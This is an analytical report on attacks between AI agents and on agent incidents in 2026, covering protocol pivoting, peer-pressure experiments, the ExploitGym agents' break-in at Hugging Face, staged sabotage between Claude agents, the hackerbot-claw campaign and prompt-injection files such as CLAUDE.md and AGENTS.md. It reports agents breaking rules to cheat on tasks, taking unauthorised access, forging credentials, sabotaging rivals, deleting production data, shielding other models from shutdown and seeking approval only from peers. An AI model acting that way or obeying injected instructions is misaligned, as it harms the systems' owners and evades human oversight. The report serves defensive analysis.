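In October 2026, several outlets reported that an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin (who also publishes as Anas Mohiuddin Syed), had made malicious instructions pass between agents at well-known organisations. He calls the technique protocol pivoting. A preprint from May, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), presents it as a new class of attack, in which an attacker enters through one protocol and exploits trust between protocols to reach something available only through another.

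Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes a chain of four steps:

1. An agent reads an injected instruction.
2. The agent uses MCP to call a tool on an internal service.
3. It delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

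At the shop, a ticket might lead the support agent to get a customer's order number through MCP, then ask the delivery company's agent over A2A to redirect the parcel. The delivery agent could arrange the redirection with a courier because the request appeared to come from the shop.

Syed's document is an Internet-Draft, which an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it. Syed does not report demonstrating the four-step chain and calls the problem an area for further analysis. At the time, he had tested his scanner for MCP flaws only on purpose-built examples.

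The October reports go further. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* credits him with demonstrations on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. He may have carried these out after writing the June draft. But the news reports do not count as independent confirmations of one another. A post by The New Oil (2026) links to an Ars Technica article about the flaws, and the title of the French report below is a translation of the post's wording.

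*Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* gives Rapid7's flaw, CVE-2026-97228, a severity score of 2.7 out of 10 and says that the company fixed it in September. Google's flaw, which scored 8, was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. An attacker could use a specially written value in a request to make the toolbox follow a redirect and send requests to an internal address. Google's fix restricts the addresses the toolbox can contact.

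Google's flaw is serious, but exploiting it does not require a second agent. An attacker who could inject instructions into the agent using the toolbox could make it send the harmful value. If the value instead arrived through a chain of agents, cutting the chain would close that route but leave the flaw in place. By the removal test, the flaw is therefore not evidence of an agent-to-agent attack. The score of 8 measures the severity of this flaw, not of protocol pivoting as a whole.

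A login requirement might not have prevented it either, because an agent with a valid login can still pass on a bad address. Syed recommends that MCP servers check the actual destination each time they connect. He also writes that MCP's specification has no binding security requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the OAuth requirement that SC Media describes in the July version.

Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. This is a strong objection to the chain in Syed's draft, which starts with an injection and continues with steps that resemble the relayed injections and confused deputies researchers had already described. Moving from MCP to A2A does not by itself make this a new kind of attack.

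The name may still be useful if it leads defenders to check what happens between protocols, where the formal analysis mentioned earlier found failures. The shop could verify every MCP login and A2A card and still lose track of whose request it was carrying out. Whatever the attack is called, the shop would need to check the customer's authority again before redirecting a parcel.

### The grades

| Attack | Grade | Result | What the attacker needs first |
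|---|---|---|---|
| False or manipulative card | 2 | Worked | An agent on the host's list, or a way to add one |
| Session smuggling | 2 | Worked | Control of a remote agent that the victim consults |
| Intercepted or altered messages | 2 | Worked, but changed only the agents' answers | Control of the messages in transit |
| Endless loop | 2 | Worked | Access as an ordinary user |
| Script in a result | 2 | File delivered; harm unknown | Control of a remote agent |
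| Protocol pivoting, full chain | 1 | Unknown | A way to place text where an agent will read it |

The internal-address attack and the flood of unfinished tasks get no agent-to-agent grade because it is unclear whether the harm depends on a second agent. The grade for protocol pivoting would rise to 3 if Syed published a test in which the attack failed without the second agent, run on one of the named organisations' systems or on a copy of its configuration.

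## Pressure from peers, with and without an attacker

An attacker who gets a false agent into a group, or takes over a genuine one, can use it to vote, argue with the other members or set an example for them to follow, without forging anyone else's messages. Agents also influence one another in these ways when nobody is attacking. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents joined an attack on another company, though no person had asked for the attack.

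### How one member can change a decision

Under the shop's voting rule, two of its three agents must approve a large refund. If each agent has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a fraudulent refund, and they make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will approve it 2.8% of the time. If an attacker controls the retrieval agent and makes it always vote yes, only one of the other two has to make a mistake, so the fraud succeeds 19% of the time even if the attacker persuades neither of them. If the retrieval agent's arguments also raise the others' error rate to 30%, the fraud succeeds 51% of the time.

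The retrieval agent may not need to argue, because it supplies the records the other agents base their votes on. *Position* (2025), a paper on building multi-agent systems responsibly, describes how agents can treat one agent's false information as valid and reinforce it by passing it on. The billing agent might see the same false record in messages from two other agents and take the second as confirmation of the first.

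A hostile agent's role can matter more than its vote. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, a blog post by computationalphilosopher, describes putting a hostile agent into a team that worked on simulations. In one role, the agent kept altering its own script, and the team's coordinator wrote a program that restored the script each time. The blogger found the results most worrying when the hostile agent was the team's auditor. It used its authority over other agents' work to put wrong calculations into all the main scripts, and put them back after its teammates removed them. This is a single informal experiment, but the same problem could arise at the shop if an attacker controlled the agent that reviews refunds.

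### Why agreement may prove little

Suppose each of the shop's agents approves 90% of genuine refunds and 10% of fraudulent ones. An approval is nine times as likely for a genuine refund as for a fraudulent one. If the agents judge independently, three approvals are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, times as likely for a genuine refund. If the three agents always give the same answer, three approvals are still only nine times as likely, because the second and third votes add no information.

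Agents built on the same model probably fall between these extremes, because the same wording may mislead all of them. Giving them different job titles helps only if it makes them check different things.

An agent may also approve another agent's work for reasons unrelated to its quality. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at two University of California campuses found that leading models would deceive, steal data and commit sabotage to stop people from shutting down other models. Those tests were about shutdowns, so they don't show that a billing agent would cover for a support agent's mistake, but they suggest that a company should test whether one agent will report another before relying on it as a supervisor.

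### How many hostile members a group can withstand

Engineers who design distributed systems have an exact limit for a related problem, which is how many members can lie before the honest ones can no longer be sure of agreeing with one another. In papers from 1980 and 1982, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that a group of n members can cope with f faulty ones only if

f < n/3

A faulty member in this sense may do anything, including telling different members different things. For seven agents, n/3 is about 2.33, so the group can cope with two faulty agents but not three. The shop's group of three agents cannot cope with any.

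A limit like this follows from how many replies an agent can safely wait for. If two of seven agents may be faulty, an agent collecting replies from all seven can wait for only five, because the faulty two might never reply. But the two missing replies might belong to honest agents that are slow, so two of the five received could be lies. The three honest replies would still outnumber them. If three agents may be faulty, the agent can count on only four replies, and three of those could be lies.

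The limit depends on the set-up. If ordinary software counts the votes, four honest agents that agree can outvote three hostile ones. Signed messages that always arrive on time can also raise the limit. The formula covers only whether the honest agents reach the same answer, and that answer may be wrong.

The formula doesn't give the probability of three faults. Designers who rely on it usually expect members to fail independently, as computers in separate buildings might. Suppose a misleading document has a 5% chance of fooling each of the seven agents. If they err independently, the chance that it fools three or more is about 0.4%. If all seven run on the same model and always respond alike, there is a 5% chance that it fools all of them. Persuasion also undermines the assumption of independence. An attacker who controls one agent and persuades two honest ones has produced three faults,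 which is more than the group can tolerate.

### A false conclusion from true statements

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested whether hostile agents could mislead others without stating anything false. One agent drafted a story from genuine fragments, such as social media posts about a real event. A second ordered the fragments to suggest a false cause. A third estimated how a victim would react and sent the work back if it was unconvincing. Accounts controlled by the attacker then published the fragments as if they came from unconnected people.

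The victims were agents that read the posts and drew conclusions about what had happened. Across 14 families of models, the attack succeeded up to 74.4% of the time against proprietary models and up to 70.6% against open-weight models. Reasoning models were more susceptible. Hu and colleagues attribute this to "overthinking", meaning that a model works hard to find a story that connects unrelated facts. Other agents then judged the victims' conclusions and accepted the false account more than 60% of the time.

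The result of the removal test differs between the two stages. A person could publish the same fragments from several accounts, so the first deception doesn't depend on the attacker using agents. The second stage does depend on influence between agents, because the judges relied on what the victims had concluded. Counting how many victims agree is also risky, since several that have read the same posts can look to a judge like independent sources. The researchers simulated the social network, so their rates don't show how often the method would work on a live one.

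Agents can also coordinate covertly, for example by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports a study in which agents colluded on prices although nobody had told them to.

### Teammates who change their minds

In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (October 2026), Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment that compared arguments with examples. The team gave an agent a report to complete for a finance department. The agent needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open, so to obey, it had to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers.

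| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder | Rate without this pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that obeying cost more than a brief look | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate agreed with the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates did so | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates did so | 98% | 44% |

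Direct arguments made the agent more obedient, and it answered one by calling the rule "categorical". Teammates that promised to obey and then reported opening the folder made it less obedient, even though they gave no reasons and did not ask it to join them. Laurmaa suggests that an agent can easily recognise an argument as pressure, whereas a teammate's reversal looks like a sign of new information.

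The agent's explanations are consistent with this. It gave none in about 90% of violations, but when it did, it cited an unverified message claiming that the restriction had been lifted. The reversals may therefore have made that claim more believable rather than pressured the agent to conform. Either way, the violation rate rose with the number of reversals in otherwise identical runs, which is good evidence that the teammates' behaviour caused the change.

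The agent did not mention a teammate's example in any of the more than 400 violations that followed a reversal. An investigator who read only its log would have found that the agent either gave no explanation for breaking the rules or blamed an unrelated message. Asking agents why they did something may therefore miss much of others' influence on them.

The percentages may not apply elsewhere. Check Point tested one agent built on one model, and designed the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without pressure. An agent that almost always obeys the rule might be harder to sway. The scripting is less of a concern, because messages from agents that had really broken the rule were just as influential in a follow-up test. Check Point sells controls for groups of agents, and Laurmaa's article ends by promoting them.

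The result suggests that an attacker may achieve more with several quiet examples than with a single clever argument. The attacker would need to control several teammates, or post under several names on a board that doesn't check them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves a break-in has worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

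METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents then joined the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. With no outside attacker involved, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

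METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out its investigation jointly with the safety organisation Redwood Research, so Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), is not separate evidence. OpenAI wrote its own report, but it supplied the data for both that report and the joint investigation, including the reasoning the agents wrote while they worked. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR's report notes it.

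Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task, as Greenblatt notes. They kept working because they believed an automated scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They had taken this belief from the published paper on ExploitGym and repeated it to one another on the board. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags at once. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal model. They had read the same paper or heard about it from peers, and their agreement did nothing to correct the mistake.

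### What shows that peers changed behaviour

The number of messages shows only that the agents communicated, and even a shared habit doesn't prove that one agent copied another. METR traced the spread of personal mailboxes on the board and found two agents that had apparently invented them independently, about five hours apart. Only a later agent's reasoning gave evidence of influence. After inspecting an existing mailbox, that agent reasoned that it would adopt "this new convention" and created its own.

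The timing of the attack also suggests peer pressure, but this evidence has the same weakness. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. After that, participation quickly rose above 90%. The agents learned of the opportunity from their peers, but hundreds of nearly identical agents, all stuck on similar tasks, might have taken it regardless of what the others thought.

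METR used AI agents to label the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when the attack was busiest. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or other agents' work records | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
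| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents thought the attack would help with their tasks, and only a minority mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Check Point's result is another reason for caution, because an agent that followed its peers might not have said so.

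The best evidence comes from cases where an agent's reasoning or actions changed in response to a particular message. One agent saw on the board the method for reading Hugging Face's files, decided it mattered more than its current project, and switched. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for permission. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering (an attempt to manipulate a person), and the agent dropped the plan. Peer influence prevented some harm in this case, although the agents were already using a system they had broken into.

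Agents also persuaded one another to give up their own chances of success. Some experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its task but could give the other agents useful information. One agent with a large remaining budget doubted that such an experiment was worthwhile. Others urged it to go ahead, and it eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR could not determine how that experiment ended. In an earlier case, an agent agreed to test a risky action at another's request, and its record stops immediately afterwards.

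A few agents had unusual influence. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work traceable to a single coordinator. OpenAI describes another agent that told the group to wait while it prepared to copy data, and others reasoned that they should respect its order. In another case, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and a peer told it to proceed within six minutes. The peer's message is evidence of pressure, but we would need to see the agent's next action to know whether the pressure worked.

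Laurmaa quotes an agent that recognised the attack as out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". He treats this as a public message that suggests but doesn't confirm peer influence. METR presents it as the agent's reasoning, which makes it somewhat better evidence, since the agent wasn't trying to justify itself to the group. But the agent gave two reasons, and the impossible task alone may have been enough to make it continue.

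### Would the agents have done it alone?

Agents break rules under pressure even without peers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows* describes a study in which models misused restricted tools in 18.6% of low-pressure tests on average, and more than twice as often under pressure such as tighter limits on time or steps. The ExploitGym agents were under similar pressure. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

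Earlier events at OpenAI suggest the same thing. On 8 May, before any message board existed, an agent in training tried to get around its internet block because it couldn't finish a task without outside files. Five days later, another agent used someone's publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file. OpenAI's account of the two events mentions no encouragement from other agents. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, so some of the willingness to do both came from training.

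The agents' willingness to break rules therefore probably didn't depend on the board, but the scale of the attack did. One agent found the credentials, others used them to gain deeper access, and hundreds used what those agents had posted. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents would probably not have reached alone. In Yang and colleagues' terms, interaction amplified the harm. The ideal comparison would run the same agents with the board switched off, but METR could not query the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it.

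Peers may also have affected whose authority the agents recognised. METR searched all its records and found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a person, and no agent tried to. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead. One agent announced a risky proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as permission. An agent can follow a rule about seeking approval and still avoid oversight if it asks only its peers.

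METR's investigators had six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read most of the records. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent analysing its record did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A second analysis agent, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the change had been approved on the message board. The investigators caught this error but expect they missed others.

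### Conflicts that researchers staged

Agents can also drive one another to break rules by getting in each other's way. Anthropic asked three Claude agents to rewrite the same software on the same machine, each in a different programming language. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* reports that none of the agents knew about the others at first, and that each came to believe the others were deliberately blocking its work. In some runs, an agent recognised the conflict and asked for human help. In others, agents stopped their rivals' programs, disabled their accounts and wrote self-replicating malware against them.

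The sabotage passes the removal test, because an agent working alone would have had no rivals to attack. But Anthropic designed the conflict, so the experiment shows that such agents can sabotage rivals, not how often companies' agents will. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told TechRadar that an attacker could provoke the same behaviour by altering a shared environment to look hostile. That is a reasonable argument from how such systems are designed, but the experiment did not test it.

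A supervisor can create similar pressure through messages. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a system, built by the security company Irregular, in which a lead agent asked an analyst agent to fetch a document. The analyst reported that it had no access, but the lead refused to accept this as a reason for failure, and the analyst eventually forged administrator credentials. The agents' instructions did not mention hacking, and nobody had planted an injection. At the shop, a manager's instruction to clear every complaint by evening might have a similar effect if one agent keeps repeating it to another.

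Some models apply this pressure readily. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* tested how far models would go when they managed other AIs. DeepSeek's model reached nearly the highest level of coercion on the study's scale, even when the researchers described it as a peer coordinator instead of a manager. It showed signs of recognising the test in ten of 30 conversations as a manager and four of 30 as a peer. It was more coercive in those conversations, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

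An agent's peers may change its behaviour even if nobody gives it orders. Emergence AI built five simulated worlds with ten agents each and gave the agents tools for theft and violence, though their instructions forbade both. Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) reports that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but began intimidating and stealing when they shared a world with other models. They may have copied their neighbours or responded to being robbed. A simulation could distinguish these explanations by letting an agent watch thefts that did not affect it.

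### Why a defender should count these cases

None of these cases proves that a hostile agent could manipulate a company's agents in real use. The agents at Hugging Face were already seeking what their peers offered, whereas an attacker would often have to persuade agents to act against their task. Check Point found that arguing for a breach could make an agent more obedient. OpenAI also ran its tests with reduced safeguards, and few companies have thousands of nearly identical agents stuck on impossible tasks. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, although its peers took part.

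A defender still has to count the incident because the harm was real. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in whether or not anyone had intended it, and a shop that lost money because its agents encouraged one another's mistakes would still bear the loss even though nobody had attacked it.

The incident also shows habits that an attacker could have exploited just by getting onto the message board. Agents there accepted work, deadlines and permission from peers whose identity they could not at first verify. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign important messages, but a signature showed only that the same agent had sent them, and at least one agent seemed to trust a signed message without checking the signature.

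### The grade and the attackerless record

Attacks that manipulate how a group votes or whether its members follow rules get a grade of 2 and are marked "worked". *Lying with Truths* shows that misled agents can pass a false conclusion to other agents that judge their work, and Check Point shows that teammates' examples can lead agents to break rules. Neither test used a deployed product.

Spreading a false belief through a group gets a 3 because a false accusation spread in Microsoft's test on its live internal platform. The attack "worked" only in the sense that it changed what agents wrote. Microsoft did not show that the belief led to a harmful decision.

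The Hugging Face incident belongs in the separate column for incidents without an attacker, with the note "confirmed harm, amplified by other agents". The experiments by Anthropic, Irregular and Emergence AI support this entry as laboratory evidence but are not incidents themselves. In another case, in October 2026, tests by Trajectory Labs reached the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Reaching an outside website isn't in itself evidence of peer pressure, so that entry should keep the influence of one agent on another marked "unclear" unless the records show that a message or example from one agent led another to the site.

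## Hostile incidents on record and what their small number shows

The Hugging Face incident had no outside attacker. In other recorded cases, someone deliberately attacked AI agents, and news reports describe one of these cases as an AI attacking another AI. The targeted agent refused to follow the attacker's instructions. The wider campaign did real damage, but it did so through ordinary software flaws.

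### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, a new GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public code repositories. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. According to SC Media, the account claimed to have scanned about 47,000 repositories for weaknesses. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes attacks on seven repositories. Varun Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells a product that blocks attacks of this kind.

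Six of the seven attacks did not need an AI agent on the victim's side. They exploited mistakes in how projects used GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as testing a proposed change. These jobs often hold credentials that let them edit the project. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, so if a job runs the proposed code with those credentials, a stranger can use them. Some targets had jobs that did this. Other targets had jobs that copied a branch or file name into a command, and the attacker chose names that the computer would run as commands. Security engineers have warned about both mistakes for years.

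At awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours. The first four failed, but the last two ran the attacker's code, and the final one also sent the attacker the job's access token. The token allowed changes to the project but expired after about an hour, and nobody has established whether the attacker used it before then.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security. The attacker stole a token with broad permissions, deleted years of releases, made the repository private and put an empty one in its place. Other companies' automated jobs failed when they tried to download Trivy.

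Accounts of the timing differ. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for Pillar Security, says the theft and the destruction both happened within a span of under 45 minutes on 28 February. Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs. It shows someone using the stolen token on 27 February, more than 15 hours before hackerbot-claw proposed its own change to Trivy, and deleting the releases on 1 March. This timeline is better supported, because the logs record what the token did. The maintainers suspect that the same attacker had used an earlier account to steal the token.

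Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker used the ones it had missed to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to code that stole credentials. This second attack may have harmed far more companies than the first, but it used conventional malware and did not depend on any agent obeying an instruction.

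Hackerbot-claw was probably also less autonomous than it claimed. The account uploaded one change 11 seconds after copying a project, which suggests automation. But Cohen also found that someone had started ten of its 69 recorded profile updates by hand, in sessions that fit one person's working hours. He concludes that a person chose the targets and used a language model to write and send the attacks.

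### How many projects the attacker compromised

Sharma variously counts at least four, five, and at least six successful attacks on the seven projects. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* reports five. Cohen confirms three, out of six projects rather than seven because his analysis leaves out RustPython, which the attacker targeted on 2 March. Comparing the results project by project resolves most of the disagreement.

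| Project | What the attacker used | Did the attacker's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | A changed script | Yes |
| Akri | A changed script | Yes |
| Trivy | A changed build step | Yes |
| Datadog's code scanner | A file name | Yes, as Datadog later confirmed |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | A branch name | Probably |
| RustPython | A branch name | In part, but the main program never ran |
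| Ambient Code's platform | Instructions to an AI reviewer | No |

The best count is therefore four confirmed successes and one probable one. A count of six is right only if RustPython's partial run is a success. InfoQ's count of five includes RustPython, which is hard to justify when the evidence for Microsoft's project is stronger. In Microsoft's case, a step that normally takes milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes.

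*When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog's account of its own case by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the attacker's second attempt ran code and added a harmless change on a new branch. Company-wide rules stopped the attacker from changing the main code, and the job exposed no critical secrets. Running code on a project's systems can lead to anything from a stray branch to the loss of the whole repository. The published accounts describe a stolen credential only at awesome-go and Trivy.

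The list of seven is incomplete too. Hamsen and colleagues traced the account's activity to nine repositories, including a second one at Datadog.

### The reviewer that refused

Ambient Code used Claude Code to review proposed changes. Claude Code reads a project's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. On 28 February, the attacker proposed a change that replaced this file with instructions to edit the project's front page, save the edit without permission and post a false approval. The review job loaded the attacker's copy of the file, so Claude Code received the hostile text in the place reserved for the owners' instructions.

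The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the injection within 82 seconds and posted a warning instead of an approval. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions disguised as a policy on consistency, and the reviewer refused those too.

The project had left the job badly exposed, because any GitHub user could start it and it had permission to change code. But Sharma notes that the reviewer's own tools only let it read changes and post comments. If the reviewer had obeyed, it could have posted the false approval as a comment, but it could not have altered the front page.

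The attacker had tried something similar at Datadog the day before. Datadog uses a Claude-based agent to assign new issues to the right team. In one issue, the attacker told the agent to relabel every open issue, and in another, to edit the file listing who is responsible for the code. The agent ignored both. Hamsen and colleagues say that even a successful injection would not have exposed sensitive secrets or changed any code.

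In Datadog's case, ordinary permissions contained an attack that had succeeded. Sharma's claim that Claude's detection was the only defence that worked during the campaign is therefore too strong.

Four refusals in four attempts are encouraging but don't show that such agents are safe. If each attempt had a 53% chance of working, four failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates for other Claude models, which vary widely. With 100 attempts, an attacker has a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the chance against the smaller Haiku 4.5 is 58.4%. If attempts are independent, at least one of four would succeed about 1% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 30% of the time against Haiku 4.5. A company that uses a small, cheap model to handle its public inbox can't assume that it would have done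 as well as Ambient Code.

### The extension that launched developers' own agents

During the same attack on Trivy, someone published two malicious versions of its extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor. They appeared on 27 and 28 February on OpenVSX, a public marketplace for extensions. Cohen believes the stolen token gave the attacker access to the credentials for publishing there.

Whenever a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents in the background (Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro) in modes that let them act without asking the developer's permission. It gave each agent the same prompt. In the first version, the prompt was about 2,000 words long and was disguised as a mandatory compliance investigation. It had instructions to collect passwords, keys and financial data and send them out through every channel the agent could find. The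 second version used a simpler prompt, with instructions to put the developer's credentials in a report and upload it to a new repository in the developer's own GitHub account, where the upload would look like normal work.

Robert reports that the extension was exposed for about 34 hours. Nobody has published the number of installations. Cohen found no public repository with the name the second prompt specified. The second version may have stolen nothing, but Cohen's search would not have found a private repository or data that the first version had sent by email. According to SC Media, Aqua removed the extension and revoked the token the attacker had used to publish it.

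The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), lists only the first malicious version, 1.8.12. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), which appeared three weeks later, also lists 1.8.13. A company that checked only the first record could have missed a machine infected through 1.8.13.

### Why these were not attacks between cooperating agents

InfoQ calls the attempt on Ambient Code's reviewer "the first documented AI-on-AI attack", which fairly describes the two sides if a language model wrote the hostile file. But the attacker's agent was never part of the reviewer's system. It submitted the file through a form open to everyone. A person could have done the same with the same result, so the attack needed only one agent, the reviewer.

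Cutting the victim's link to the hostile agent would stop session smuggling, but there was no such link at Ambient Code.

The attempt could have become an agent-to-agent attack if the reviewer had posted the false approval and a second agent had merged the change because of it. Lisichkin's adk-python attack used a similar handoff, but he was a researcher testing a copy. A merged CLAUDE.md would also have reached every later Claude session on the project, a risk the reviewer noted in its warning.

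The Trivy extension involved up to five agents on each machine, but none of them read anything that another had written. A developer with only one of the five installed would have faced the same attack. The extension could have searched the disk for credentials itself, as the malware published in March did. Using the agents saved the attacker from writing that code and may have made the theft harder to notice.

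### Hostile injections against single agents

Attackers have also targeted single agents elsewhere. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. In one, the attacker hid an instruction in an issue where an agent would read it but people viewing the web page would not see it. In another, a false feature request led a bot to propose a change to a documentation site. If someone had accepted the change, the site would have run a script that stole visitors' login sessions.

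The bot in the second case obeyed, but the repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test injections. The case shows that an attacker was preparing and had a technique that worked, but there is no known victim. It is separate from a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub tool that Microsoft found in its own lab and Anthropic fixed in May 2026.

In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* described an attack on a real customer's computer. The security company Forever Security found a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Many coding agents treat a file with that name as instructions, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and steal login tokens. Forever Security says it stopped the attack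 before it did meaningful damage. The company doesn't know how the file got there but suspects a website dropped it, since browsers can save such files without asking. Its researchers later made the attack work on Codex and Claude Code.

The only evidence for the customer's case comes from Forever Security, and it is unclear from TechRadar's account how far the customer's agent had got. If the five grades applied to attacks on single agents, the case would be a 4.

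The attack on Cline, a coding agent, caused confirmed harm. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that on 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that AgentWorm later targeted. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

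The token may have come from a prompt injection. Cline used a Claude-based agent to sort new issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) shows that anyone with a GitHub account could have injected instructions into this agent from 21 December to 9 February. The attacker could then have planted files in a store that Cline's release jobs also used, and taken the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan had reported the flaw to Cline privately. He says in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database that he tested it only on a copy of the repository.

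*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says somebody else found Khan's test before he published it and used the injection to steal Cline's credentials. This is the most likely explanation, though the AI Incident Database still describes the method as "suspected" in one headline. If this explanation and Khan's dates are right, the attacker took the token at least eight days before using it. The case would then be a 5 for an attack on a single agent.

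The Cline case is the closest of these to a hostile agent-to-agent attack, but only the agent that sorted issues had to obey the attacker, although the title of that article makes the case sound like a chain of three agents. The release jobs were ordinary automation. Cline was the product the attacker altered, and OpenClaw was the software the altered version installed. Neither had to read a message from another agent. The injection and the theft would have happened in the same way if the attacker had installed a program that wasn't an agent.

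### Cyera's count of 344 cases

Larger counts of agent incidents also need careful reading, because they can include incidents that weren't attacks. Cyera, a data-security company, reviewed 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports that 344 of them were relevant to businesses and that in 188 of those an AI system caused harm in a company's live systems without any attacker.

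Cyera doesn't say that the other 156 incidents were attacks, and neither version of its article gives a number for hostile attacks. In the main version, the 344 are incidents "relevant to the enterprise". In the other, Halamish and Tokarev call all 344 verified cases of damage by agents.

The examples are mostly accidents involving one agent with too much access. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the production database and its backups. An internal agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted part of a live system while trying to fix a fault, which led to an outage of about 13 hours. The category for service disruption also includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. Other examples are single users' complaints on GitHub, including one that Claude Code moved about $1,400 in cryptocurrency between a user's accounts when asked only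 to close a trade. None of the cases Halamish and Tokarev describe in detail depended on one agent influencing another, so the count provides almost no evidence about agent-to-agent attacks.

The subtotals are also hard to reconcile. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the article doesn't say so. It gives 22 cases of data exposure in one place and 18 in another, and 65 deletions in the text but 69 in a chart. Cyera used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records before people reviewed them, so another team might well have arrived at different numbers.

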